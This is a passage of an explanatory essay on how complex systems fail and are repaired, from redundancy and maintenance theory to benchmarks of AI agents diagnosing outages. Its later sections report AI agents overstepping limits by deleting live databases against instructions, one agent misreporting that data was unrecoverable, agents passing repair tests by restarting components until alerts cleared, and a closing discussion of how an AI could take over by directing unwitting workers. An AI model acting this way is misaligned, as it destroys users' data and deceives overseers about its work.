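The beta-factor calculation also applies when one AI model checks another. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one task out of 100, and a second model misses 10% of the errors that don't come from misconceptions the two share. If they share none, one task in 1,000 ends in an undetected error. If half of the first model's errors come from shared misconceptions, and the second model never catches those, it misses 55% of all errors, and about one task in 180 ends in an undetected error. The checker still helps, but undetected errors are more than five times as common as they would be if the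 models shared no misconceptions.

These studies tested how models answer questions, not how well they find errors in someone else's work. A model may notice a mistake on review that it would have made itself, especially if told to look for faults. Checking work against a different kind of evidence is safer than checking it with a different model, for the same reason that Bishop prefers a separate shutdown system to a second program. Running the code, reading a physical sensor or passing a proof to a proof checker can expose an error that every model misses.

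### Are serious accidents inevitable?

If backups share weaknesses with the equipment they protect, perhaps no amount of care can prevent a disaster. Charles Perrow argued this for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding interactions that nobody understands. He also doubted that an organisation could both give people on the spot the freedom to improvise, which they need to handle unexpected interactions, and maintain the strict central control that tight coupling requires.

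In the late 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to run hazardous technology safely. They spent long periods on US Navy aircraft carriers and with air traffic controllers. On a carrier, orders normally come down through the ranks, but during busy flight operations, decisions pass to whoever knows most, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Several people watch each approach from different positions, so they are more like Bishop's separate safety systems than a copied computer. Crews train constantly and report their own mistakes. The researchers concluded that organisations can run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, and their work became known as high-reliability theory.

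The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, so he expected the more optimistic theory to fit that history better. Instead he found a long series of false alarms and near-accidents, and organisations that sometimes hid their errors rather than learning from them.

One of Sagan's cases is a bomber that the US Air Force kept circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, in the 1960s as a backup. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the base had been attacked or its communications had merely broken down. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that a nuclear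 explosion could have knocked out both the radar and its backup, just as a Soviet attack would have. He later added that redundancy can also backfire because people may take less care when they expect someone else to catch a problem, and managers may use the extra safety margin to run the system harder.

Sagan's evidence shows that luck contributed to a safety record that looked excellent from outside. It does not show that accidents were bound to happen, because in each near-accident something or someone stopped the sequence of events. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never claimed that organisations could prevent every accident, and that the two theories were less opposed than Sagan made out.

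Both theories are hard to test. Perrow's followers can attribute a long safe record to luck, and admirers of a supposedly reliable organisation can say after a disaster that it had stopped behaving like a reliable organisation. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so it could not tell which habits made the difference. Critics have also questioned whether air traffic control is tightly coupled at all, given the wide spacing between aircraft.

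Calling accidents "inevitable" also leaves out how often they happen. Suppose the world runs 400 reactors for 40 years, or 16,000 reactor-years. If each reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, the chance of at least one accident is about 80%. At one in 100,000, it is about 15%. Perrow is right that any risk above zero produces an accident eventually, but a tenfold improvement could still mean that most generations never see one. Even 40 years without an accident would not firmly distinguish the two rates, because that would happen about 20% of the time at the higher rate.

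The roughly tenfold fall in common-cause events at US nuclear plants is some evidence for the optimists, because Perrow considered such plants the least manageable kind of system. The evidence is not conclusive, because most of those events were far from being accidents, and a rare flood or earthquake may expose a weakness that did not show up in years of routine records. Perrow's advice depended on how much harm an accident could do as well as how likely it was. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but he thought aviation and chemical plants were worth keeping and improving, because their accidents kill fewer people and the industries learn from them.

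## How people find faults and keep systems running

No system can avoid every failure, so its users also depend on how quickly people repair it. Engineers combine the two in one figure:

- Availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair is available 1,000 ÷ 1,001 of the time, or 99.9%. If the repair takes ten hours, availability drops to 99.0%, and downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to about 87. Without faster repairs, engineers would have to make failures ten times as rare to get back to 99.9%.

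Repair time here runs from the first sign of trouble until service returns, and fixing the fault is often the shortest part. In November 2025, Cloudflare took about three hours to work out what was wrong, then fixed it by sending out an older file. The formula also treats ten short failures as equal to one long failure with the same total downtime, although a failure of less than a minute can be disastrous at the wrong moment.

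### Troubleshooting a spacecraft

Troubleshooting usually has seven steps, although engineers often have to repeat some of them. The repair of Voyager 1, a NASA spacecraft launched in 1977, shows all seven. The spacecraft was more than 24 billion kilometres away, so nobody could replace a part, and engineers had to wait about 45 hours for a reply to each command.

1. Notice. On 14 November 2023 the spacecraft stopped sending readable data. Its radio signal was steady but carried a repeating pattern.
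2. Stabilise. Voyager still received commands and otherwise worked normally, according to NASA (2024), so engineers had time to think. They restarted the computer they suspected, which did not help.
3. Form hypotheses. The unit that passes data to the radio seemed to have failed, as PC Gamer's *NASA manages to fix Voyager's garbled data problem* explains. The alternative was a fault in the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages the data for that unit.
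4. Isolate. On 1 March 2024 engineers sent a "poke", a command that made the computer try different sequences in its software. Part of the reply looked different from the usual pattern, and it turned out to contain a copy of the computer's memory.
5. Test. They compared this copy with an earlier one and found that about 3% of the memory was corrupted. The damage came from a single chip.
6. Repair. The lost code was too long to fit in any one free space. Engineers divided it up, stored the pieces in different places and corrected the references between them. They sent the first piece on 18 April.
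7. Confirm. On 20 April, by the dates in Space Daily, they learned that it had worked. By mid-June all four of the spacecraft's working science instruments were sending usable data.

The first readable reply came 158 days after the fault appeared, and 108 of those days had passed before engineers sent the poke. Diagnosis was slow because the engineers had to understand a computer from the 1970s, partly from what Universe Today describes as old engineering documents and manuals. Distance accounted for little of the delay. The engineers never established whether a high-energy particle or wear had destroyed the chip, but they didn't need to know this to make the repair.

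Some of these steps can conflict. Restarting a computer may restore service but erase the evidence of what went wrong. Isolating a fault is quickest when each test rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so finding a fault in a chain of 64 parts takes at most six tests. This method works only if the fault is present during every test.

### What technicians learn from one another

Manuals are less useful when a machine fails in a way its designers did not foresee. In the 1980s the anthropologist Julian Orr studied the technicians who serviced Xerox photocopiers. Their manuals prescribed a sequence of tests without explaining what each test was for. For difficult faults, technicians relied on stories about earlier ones, which they told one another over meals and during repairs. *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) describes these "war stories" as the community's memory. A story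 includes the circumstances of a fault, so listeners can judge whether it applies to the machine in front of them.

*The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, by the writer Stewart Brand, describes how two technicians traced a fault in a Xerox copier. Xerox had redesigned a circuit board so that a short circuit in a part called a dicorotron no longer burned the board out. Instead, the copier shut down and displayed an error code whose manual page did not mention dicorotrons. If a technician ran the machine to failure enough times, a second code occasionally appeared that led to the right part. The two technicians had spent four hours finding this out, but anyone who heard their story could check the dicorotrons first.

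Technicians also got evidence from customers, since misuse caused about half the problems. One technician began a visit by looking through the wastepaper bin, where spoiled copies showed that the machine had a different fault from the one the customer had reported.

Orr watched a few teams closely and did not measure how much time the stories saved. A later Xerox project gives a rough idea. Technicians wrote short tips, each describing a problem, its cause and a solution, and experienced colleagues checked the tips before they went into a shared database called Eureka. In France, 40 technicians who used an early version for two months spent about 10% less on parts and 10% less time on repairs than 40 similar technicians without it. The database's designers ran this trial, but Xerox later saved 5% to 8% on maintenance in Canada. In 1991, technicians had been less impressed by an expert system,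 a program meant to diagnose faults for them, because it covered only common faults that they could already fix.

Xerox also tried giving radios to technicians in the Denver area, because most of them worked alone. Orr and Crowfoot record that the trial's planners worried the company would add to the workload if radios made the work more efficient. According to Brand, head office did decide it could employ fewer technicians.

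### Why engineers' knowledge goes out of date

Large software systems change every day, so what an engineer knows about them soon becomes wrong. In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to examine three recent breakdowns at technology companies. Their report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, is named after a snowstorm that stranded some of them there. Nobody can see running software directly, so engineers interpret what is on their screens using a mental model of how the system works. The report calls these models "sure to be incomplete, buggy" and says they quickly become stale.

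In one of the breakdowns, engineers changed an installation script to set up a single test server. They believed the change could affect only that machine, but several hundred others picked it up automatically and began installing software that would not start. The site kept running on a few servers whose automatic updates happened to be broken. Some of the monitoring tools depended on the same software, so they failed when the engineers needed them.

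In another case, a server became so slow that even listing its files took minutes. A security program was recording every command in a log, and the log was blocked because a downstream program could barely accept new entries. The engineers searched the server and the internal network first, and considered the downstream program only late in the search.

The engineers in these cases started with inaccurate models but revised them quickly. They formed and dropped several hypotheses, and preferred basic commands and raw logs to automated displays, which mostly show problems that somebody has anticipated. Working together also took effort, because they had to brief each new arrival and managers wanted estimates from the people doing the repair. *STELLA* (acolyer, 2020) points out that experts usually join after the first attempts have failed, so they get the hardest problems, which those attempts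 may have changed.

The companies chose the cases themselves, and in all three the engineers contained the trouble before it became a full outage. The report is therefore good evidence of how capable teams work, but it can't show which habits separate them from less capable ones.

### When to replace a part

Maintenance is meant to prevent such emergencies. The simplest strategy is to run a part until it fails, which makes sense if the part is cheap and its failure is harmless, as with a light bulb. Scheduled maintenance means overhauling or replacing a part at a fixed age. Condition-based maintenance means inspecting the part and acting only when it shows signs of decay.

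Airlines used to rely heavily on scheduled overhauls. They assumed that mechanical parts wear out, so more frequent overhauls must make them more reliable. A joint task force of airlines and the FAA rejected that link in 1961, according to Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*. In 1978 Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines published the evidence. They had plotted how the chance of failure changed with age for many aircraft components, and found six patterns:

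| Chance of failure as the component ages | Share of components |
|---|---|
| High at first, then steady, then rising sharply | 4% |
| Steady, then rising sharply | 2% |
| Rising gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Low when new, then quickly reaching a steady level | 7% |
| Constant | 14% |
| High at first, then steady or rising very slowly | 68% |

Only the first two patterns, 6% of components, had a clear wear-out age. For the 89% in the last three rows, an age limit could not improve reliability. WBDG, a guide to building engineering, quotes their conclusion that maintenance based only on age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate". A complex component contains many parts that fail for different reasons at different ages, so its failure rate stays roughly level. Simple items such as tyres and brake pads do wear out, and so do corroding pipes.

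Even when equipment fails more often with age, overhauls can take a lot of work for each failure they prevent. The failure rate of the Boeing 737's engine rose gradually with age. Without an age limit, a fleet would have about 552 engine failures in a million hours of running. Overhauling every engine that reached 2,000 hours would cut that to 416, but mechanics would have to overhaul about 302 working engines, more than two for each failure prevented.

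Overhauling components in the largest group in the table can make them more likely to fail. These components fail most often when they are new or just out of the workshop, because of bad parts and assembly mistakes. If a component has already passed this risky period, an overhaul puts it back at the start.

The records cannot show wear-out at an age that no component has yet reached. The US Navy later used the same approach to lengthen or drop many submarine overhauls. Reliabilityweb notes that the Navy's figures also could not predict failures beyond the ages it had studied.

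Condition-based maintenance needs a sign of decay that inspectors can detect and a reasonably predictable delay between that sign and failure. On one type of jet engine, bolts inside the turbine sometimes broke. Mechanics checked for broken bolts by turning the fan slowly by hand and listening at the back for rattling. An engine with three or fewer broken bolts could stay in service, but one with four or more needed an internal inspection within 75 hours.

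A backup that is switched off may give no sign at all, so someone has to try it out from time to time. If it is equally likely to break on any day, the share of time for which it is broken without anyone knowing is roughly:

- Test interval ÷ (2 × mean time between failures)

A backup that breaks once every ten years on average is out of order about 5% of the time if engineers test it yearly, and about 0.4% of the time if they test it monthly.

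### The Dali: a loose wire that inspection missed

On 26 March 2024 the containership *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge collapsed, and six road workers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), traced the first blackout to one loose wire on a ship with thousands of such connections. During the ship's construction, someone had fitted a label too close to the end of the wire. The label made the end too thick to go fully into its socket, so the wire could touch the clamp inside without being gripped.

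The wire carried a current that held a circuit breaker closed. When the wire lost contact, the breaker opened and cut off a transformer. The lights, the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pump lost power, and the engine shut down. No alarm gave warning, because an operator who opened the breaker on purpose would have interrupted the same circuit.

The ship's crew restored power by hand in 58 seconds. If they had set the breakers to automatic, a second transformer would have taken over in about 10 seconds. A 48-second difference has no visible effect on availability over a year, but the ship hit the bridge about four minutes after first losing power. It lost power again before the collision because the crew was supplying two generators with fuel from a pump meant for cleaning the pipes, and that pump did not restart by itself.

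Three days earlier, the crew had completed a six-monthly inspection of the switchboard and reported nothing abnormal. Their instructions covered loose screws and the condition of terminals, but not how to check each wire. Checking thousands of wires by hand would have meant switching off equipment, and the NTSB warns that repeated handling could itself damage the connections. Nowlan and Heap found the same problem with overhauls.

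The investigators recommended infrared cameras, which can show a poor connection as a warm spot without anyone touching it. A camera might still have missed this connection, because the transformer had been out of use for at least seven months, until the day before the accident. While its breaker was open, the wire would have carried no current, so it would probably have looked normal on the day of the inspection. The crew would have had to switch the transformer on before using the camera. The ship's operator, Synergy, now requires its crews to switch between transformers twice a year, which also tests the spare.

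Engineers took four weeks after the accident to find the loose wire. On 10 April the breaker worked several times in a row, and specialists finished their examination without finding the cause. They left the transformer running to see what would happen, and two days later the ship blacked out again. After another blackout on 29 April, engineers checked the circuits wire by wire and found the loose connection. When they pulled the wire out, the power immediately failed in the same way.

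Being able to cause the blackout on demand mattered because waiting to see whether an intermittent fault returns is a slow way to confirm a repair. If such a fault occurs at random, once every five days on average, engineers need 15 days without a failure before they can be 95% confident that it is gone.

The *Dali*'s ten engineering staff were all on their first contract aboard and had served for one to eight months. This is common in shipping. They learned to run the machinery partly from their predecessors' notes, which can pass on bad habits as well as good ones. The company's inspectors had photographed the cleaning pump in August 2023 and February 2024 without comment, and it was not on their list of things to check.

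### Ageing equipment and too few people

Owners often postpone maintenance, as National Grid did at North Hyde, because one more delay seldom does any harm. But the overdue work accumulates. If equipment lasts 40 years and its ages are evenly spread, the owner has to replace 2.5% of it each year. An owner who replaces only 1.5% will have a tenth of the equipment overdue after ten years.

In the United States, 31% of electricity transmission equipment and 46% of local distribution equipment is beyond its useful life, according to a Bank of America analysis reported by Fortune (2025). Utilities spent $63 billion on replacements and upgrades in 2024, about twice what they spent on new lines and substations. Nowlan and Heap's findings are a reason not to treat these percentages as a forecast of failures. Old equipment may run well for years, but it needs closer inspection, and spare parts and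 people who understand it become harder to find.

Shortages of skilled staff are harder to measure. In 2025 the FAA had about 3,500 fewer air traffic controllers than its target. That year Boeing forecast that airlines would need 710,000 new maintenance technicians over the next 20 years. Boeing's figure covers growth and retirements, so it does not show how many jobs were vacant.

A shortage lengthens repairs because faults have to wait for someone to become free. Suppose one crew looks after a set of machines, each of which runs for 1,000 hours between failures. Repairs take four hours on average, and faults arrive at random. Standard queueing theory gives these results:

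| Share of time the crew is busy | Average wait before a repair starts | Availability of each machine |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3 hours | 99.3% |
| 80% | 16 hours | 98.0% |
| 90% | 36 hours | 96.2% |

If two crews are each busy 45% of the time, one crew could do the work of both, but the average wait would rise from 3 hours to 36. Busy crews also have less time for inspections and for the kind of conversations in which Xerox's technicians learned from one another.

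### How long systems could run unattended

Nobody has tested how long a country's infrastructure would last without people. SNAFUcatchers estimate that without engineers looking after them, large internet services would stop working, "many in days, most in weeks, all within a year". This is a judgement by experienced people, not a measurement.

Hardware can last longer when its owners plan for isolation. In 2018 Microsoft sealed a small data centre in a steel container filled with nitrogen and left it on the seabed off Scotland for two years. Eight of its 855 servers failed, about an eighth of the rate in a comparable group on land. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping the equipment had helped. Staff could still manage the software remotely. In 2020 NASA could not send commands to Voyager 2 for more than seven months while it upgraded the only antenna powerful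 enough to reach the spacecraft. Voyager 2 kept working and sending data during that time.

Power grids need much closer attention. National Geographic describes human operators as essential to the US electricity system, and suggests that small local grids with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls would need much less supervision. In the 2003 blackout, the cascade began less than two hours after FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms, which suggests that a large grid may fail quickly without close supervision. The network might have lasted much longer on a day with lower demand and no trees touching the lines.

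A useful measure of dangerous equipment is how long it stays safe after it stops working. A nuclear reactor's fuel, for example, keeps giving off heat after shutdown. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep the fuel cool for 72 hours after an accident without operators or outside power. After that, someone has to add water to the tank that cools the containment building.

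## How well AI can diagnose and repair technical systems

The engineers who saved Voyager 1 had to detect a fault, find its cause, choose a repair and carry it out. AI now does parts of all four tasks, but it does much more in software than in physical equipment:

| Task | Online services | Physical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | Automatic, often with simple statistics | Automatic where owners have fitted sensors |
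| Finding the cause | AI agents often name the right component | AI suggests causes and people inspect |
| Choosing a repair | AI agents pick from a few standard actions | Mostly people |
| Carrying it out | AI agents act, often with a person's approval | People, helped by a few specialised robots |

The software company Atlassian described its approach to the first two tasks in an article for CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports cloud software. Its system monitors each service's request rate, errors and delays, and flags any value that is far from normal. Atlassian's engineers had planned to use complex machine learning for this, but simple statistics worked surprisingly well and were easier to debug. To find the cause, the system uses a map of which services call which. If a checkout service calls a payment service and both have problems, but the payment service's problems started first,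 the payment service is more likely to be the cause. Engineers receive a ranked list of possible causes with the evidence for each, and check it themselves.

Choosing a repair is often simple for online services, because engineers want to restore service before they correct the underlying fault. In a simulated outage described by Google Cloud, the Gemini model matches the symptoms to one of a fixed set of actions, such as diverting traffic, rolling back a change, restarting or adding capacity. A person approves every change to the live system, as Lee noted in *Google's Gemini SRE Playbook* (2026). In other cases, Google's agents act without approval, according to Google Cloud's *AI in SRE*.

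### How researchers test diagnosis and repair

Researchers usually break a system on purpose, so that they know the right answer. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, built 90 such problems, which work like this:

1. The test starts an application made of many small cooperating programs, with simulated customers using it.
2. It injects a fault. For example, it changes a setting so that one program listens on the wrong network port and the others cannot reach it.
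3. In some runs it adds noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances that have nothing to do with the fault.
4. The agent gets logs, performance measurements and a command line, but no description of the problem.
5. The agent submits a written diagnosis. A separate language model compares it with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and at least seven answers must be yes.
6. The agent attempts a repair, and a program checks whether the fault has gone and the application is healthy.

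The grading model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Repairs are easy to grade incorrectly. In ITBench, an earlier test from IBM, an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems by restarting components until the alert cleared, without fixing anything.

In many other tests, the agent gets a saved copy of the logs and measurements and only has to identify the cause, not repair the system. This takes fewer resources and gives every agent the same evidence.

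### Finding the cause

The best AI agents are now good at identifying the faulty component from a saved record of a failure. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested agents and other methods on 90 cases from eight public collections, including ITBench and OpenRCA. GPT-6.1 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, ranked the right component first in 87.0% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 86.7%. The best method without a language model reached 38.9%, and random guessing 5.5%. The most accurate run took under five minutes and cost about 26 cents per case.

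Agents that chose their own next step did better than agents that followed a procedure written by experts. In one case, an online shop's cart program could not connect to its inventory program. The inventory program produced no errors because requests had stopped reaching it. One agent with a fixed procedure never read the logs and identified the cart as the cause. Another followed the chain of failing calls but also stopped at the cart. An agent free to search found 1,291 log lines recording refused connections and identified the inventory program as the cause.

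The test was easier than diagnosing a real outage. Every agent was given the time the trouble started and a list of possible causes. The test also excluded 56 candidate cases because the records held no evidence of the fault, but an engineer on duty cannot skip an outage for that reason.

Stricter scoring lowers the results considerably. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a version of IBM's test, gives a model no credit if it misses any true cause, and deducts marks for naming wrong components. A model that names the only true cause and one wrong component scores 50%. When the test came out in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. The top three in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* are now GPT-5.6 Sol with 56.2%, Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and used the fewest steps, is not in the top three.

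A model can also name the right component for the wrong reason. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could trace how a fault had led to the symptoms. On average, the models found at least one correct component in 76.0% of cases, but correctly traced the chain of events from it to the symptoms in only 61.5%. They named the exact set of causes in 20.7%. On the original OpenRCA benchmark, Claude 3.5 had the best early result, about 11%, and LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%.

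### Choosing and making the repair

In SREGym, which tests diagnosis and repair together, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code did best. Running on the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, it got both right in 60.7% of attempts, and in 53.7% when there was noise. All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible oddity they found, even when it was noise. They did reasonably well on problems taken from ITBench and a similar test, AIOpsLab, but much worse on kinds of failure that earlier tests had not included:

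| Agent and model (without noise) | Problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |

There were only 13 problems of the new kinds, so the figures in the last column are rough. In one problem, reads from a disk failed now and then. In every reported run, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's code and didn't check the disk. In the metastable failures, such as a retry storm, no agent identified both conditions that kept the failure going. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

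Agents sometimes repaired a system they had misdiagnosed. Repairs worked in 22% to 62% of cases after a wrong diagnosis, depending on the agent and the noise, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct one. Some agents dropped the wrong diagnosis when the trouble continued, and tried something else. Others applied a standard remedy that happened to work. That restores service, but people may then close the case while the fault is still there.

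Overlapping faults are much harder. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time, and called on each agent every two minutes. Agents earned credit for linking alerts to a fault, locating it and repairing it. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, and a set of fixed rules with no language model came second with 33.5. The test removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and in the main results no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before then. With one of the agents, 50% more customer traffic suffered errors or delays than when nobody intervened.

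Few real services have 60 faults in an hour, and the tests used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are not the strongest models. The results still suggest that agents handle a smaller share of faults when there are more of them. One agent dealt fully with 16.7% of faults in runs with five, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the full test, although the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

### What companies report

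Companies already use such agents on live systems, but vendors publish little about their accuracy. The monitoring company Datadog's agent had run tens of thousands of investigations before its general release, according to APMdigest. Datadog advertises that the agent cuts the time to resolve a problem "by up to 95%", which is a best case, not an average. In *9 Platforms with AI Root Cause Analysis*, Shah (2026) found no accuracy figures in the public documentation for the diagnosis tools of Datadog and four competitors.

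*AI Root Cause Analysis* (Hingel, 2026) cites Meta's finding that the true cause was among its system's top five suggestions in 42% of investigations. That figure dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how well current models perform.

Accuracy is also hard to measure outside a test, because the cause of a real fault isn't known in advance. Atlassian records whether its engineers accept or reject each AI suggestion, but an engineer in a hurry may accept a plausible explanation that is wrong.

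### Predicting failures in physical equipment

Predictive maintenance is a form of condition-based maintenance in which software uses sensor readings to estimate when a machine will fail. The signs are sometimes simple physics. If the outer ring of a ball bearing has a pit, each passing ball makes a small knock. For the commonest kind of bearing:

- Knocks per second = (number of balls ÷ 2) × turns per second × (1 − ball diameter ÷ bearing diameter)

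If a bearing has nine balls, it turns 30 times per second, and its balls are a fifth of its diameter (measured between the centres of opposite balls), a damaged outer ring causes 4.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 108 knocks per second. Growing vibration at that frequency points to the outer ring. Machine learning is more useful where no such formula exists, for example when a compressor's temperature, pressure and power use each look normal but are abnormal in combination.

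Failures are rare, so even an accurate system gives many false alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps, and 1% of them will break down in the next month. Its software flags 90% of the pumps that are about to fail, and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones:

- Correct alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50
- Share of alarms that are correct: 9 ÷ 59 ≈ 15%

Whether this is good enough depends on what the company does about an alarm. If a breakdown costs $20,000 and an inspection $1,000, the company spends $59,000 on inspections and can avoid up to $180,000 of breakdowns. If a crew has to take each flagged pump apart at a cost of $5,000, the company spends $295,000 and loses money. The crew may also stop believing the alarms, like the people in Bliss's experiment. If the system wrongly flagged 0.5% of healthy pumps instead of 5%, about 64% of its alarms would be correct.

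To learn to recognize specific faults, the software needs examples of machines that failed, but well-run companies have few because they repair important machines early. Many systems therefore learn what normal operation looks like and flag any departure from it. They may flag a healthy pump that is working harder because the day is hot.

Results in the field are mixed. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 5,600 flights for maintenance reasons in 2010 and only 55 in 2018, and gives predictive maintenance much of the credit. But it also retired old types of aircraft in those years, so the improvement cannot all be due to predictive maintenance. The F-35 fighter's built-in diagnostic system was supposed to run for 50 flight hours between false alarms, but Pentagon testers reported in early 2015 that it was running for less than one. Pentagon policy had called for predictive maintenance since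 the 2000s, but the US congressional audit office found in December 2022 that the armed services had made limited progress with it and did not consistently measure whether it worked.

### How much robots can repair

Robots already inspect many places that are dangerous or awkward for people. Drones photograph power lines, and four-legged robots walk through refineries and read gauges. Repair robots are rarer, and each is usually built for one job. One, called CISBOT, crawls through cast-iron gas mains in New York and seals leaking joints while the gas is still flowing. People dig a hole to reach the pipe, put the robot in and steer it.

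Unfamiliar conditions make even a small job slow. In 2024 the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant used a telescopic device to collect a first sample of melted fuel. The first attempt stopped because workers had assembled the device's pipes in the wrong order, and a later attempt stopped because the device's cameras failed. After more than two months, the owner had retrieved 0.7 grams of the estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel.

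AI has made robots more adaptable since then. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Such a model would have had little chance at this a few years ago.

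Neither was designed as a test of repair. A repair often has many steps, and a robot that completes each step with 96% success and cannot try again finishes a 20-step repair only 44% of the time. Robots that notice and correct their own mistakes will do better. On a production line, parts arrive undamaged and more or less where the robot expects them. A repairer may have to deal with a rusted bolt, a cramped space, a missing drawing or a cable that might be live, and has to decide whether to touch anything at all. A simulation includes such problems only if somebody programs them in. Most broken machinery is in an unstructured environment, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that robots still struggle in such environments.

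### Outages caused by AI agents

An AI agent that can repair a live system can also damage it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it with a rollback. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate live databases from test ones automatically.

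The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a service that shows customers their cloud spending was down for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". An engineer had broader permissions than intended, and Amazon argued that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same outage. It also began requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

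Amazon is right that the permissions were a human mistake, but permissions that are safe for a cautious employee may not be safe for an AI agent. Most engineers would hesitate before deleting a working service to fix a smaller problem, even if their permissions allowed it.

At least three similar cases followed in 2026, although the public accounts of them are thin:

- In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026). Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, adds that the agent had found an access key in the company's code, and that the backups went too.
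- In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.
- In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, 2026). It had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

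Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such harm. Its count does not show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed safely. People also make destructive mistakes. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted a live database while working on what he thought was a different server, and several of the company's backup methods turned out not to work. Nobody has published a good comparison of how often people and agents make such mistakes when doing the same work.

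Most of the precautions are old. An agent can work on a copy of the system, hold a key that does not allow deletion, or need a person's approval for anything irreversible. Backups should be out of its reach, because an agent whose key opens both the database and its backups can delete both. Stratus had the highest repair rate in SREGym, 78.5% without noise, and Clark and colleagues attribute this to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again. Undoing works for a changed setting, but it would not have helped Cursor's user, whose backups were gone.

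### Would advanced AI still need human repair crews?

Some people take comfort from AI's reliance on human maintenance. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that an AI that wiped out humanity would soon stop working as well. AI runs on chips and electricity, which depend on mines, factories, power stations and transport, and people operate and repair all of these.

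This is hard to dispute as a description of the present. SNAFUcatchers thought that large internet services would all fail within a year without their engineers, and no existing robot could replace the crews who repair a power grid after a storm. People disagree about how long this dependence on human workers will last and how much protection it gives.

Robots may improve quickly once AI can do most of the design work. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, argues that robots and the factories that make them could eventually double in number about once a year, using current physical technology. If the world had 50,000 robots capable of general repair work, yearly doubling would take about seven years to bring the total to six million, roughly the number of Americans who work in installation, maintenance and repair. This calculation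 assumes that such robots already exist, and developing the first one may take longer than the seven years of doubling.

AI could also direct human workers. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to come before the robot factories and think it could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a darker version, in which an AI pays or persuades people to do physical work and they don't know who they are working for.

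This reply is the more serious one for now because it doesn't depend on advances in robotics. Technicians already travel to sites they have never seen and follow instructions from a screen. They could refuse to help an AI that was doing harm, but only if they could recognise the harm from their part of the work, and a technician asked to replace one router seldom knows what the whole network is for.

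## What it takes to trust AI with industrial control

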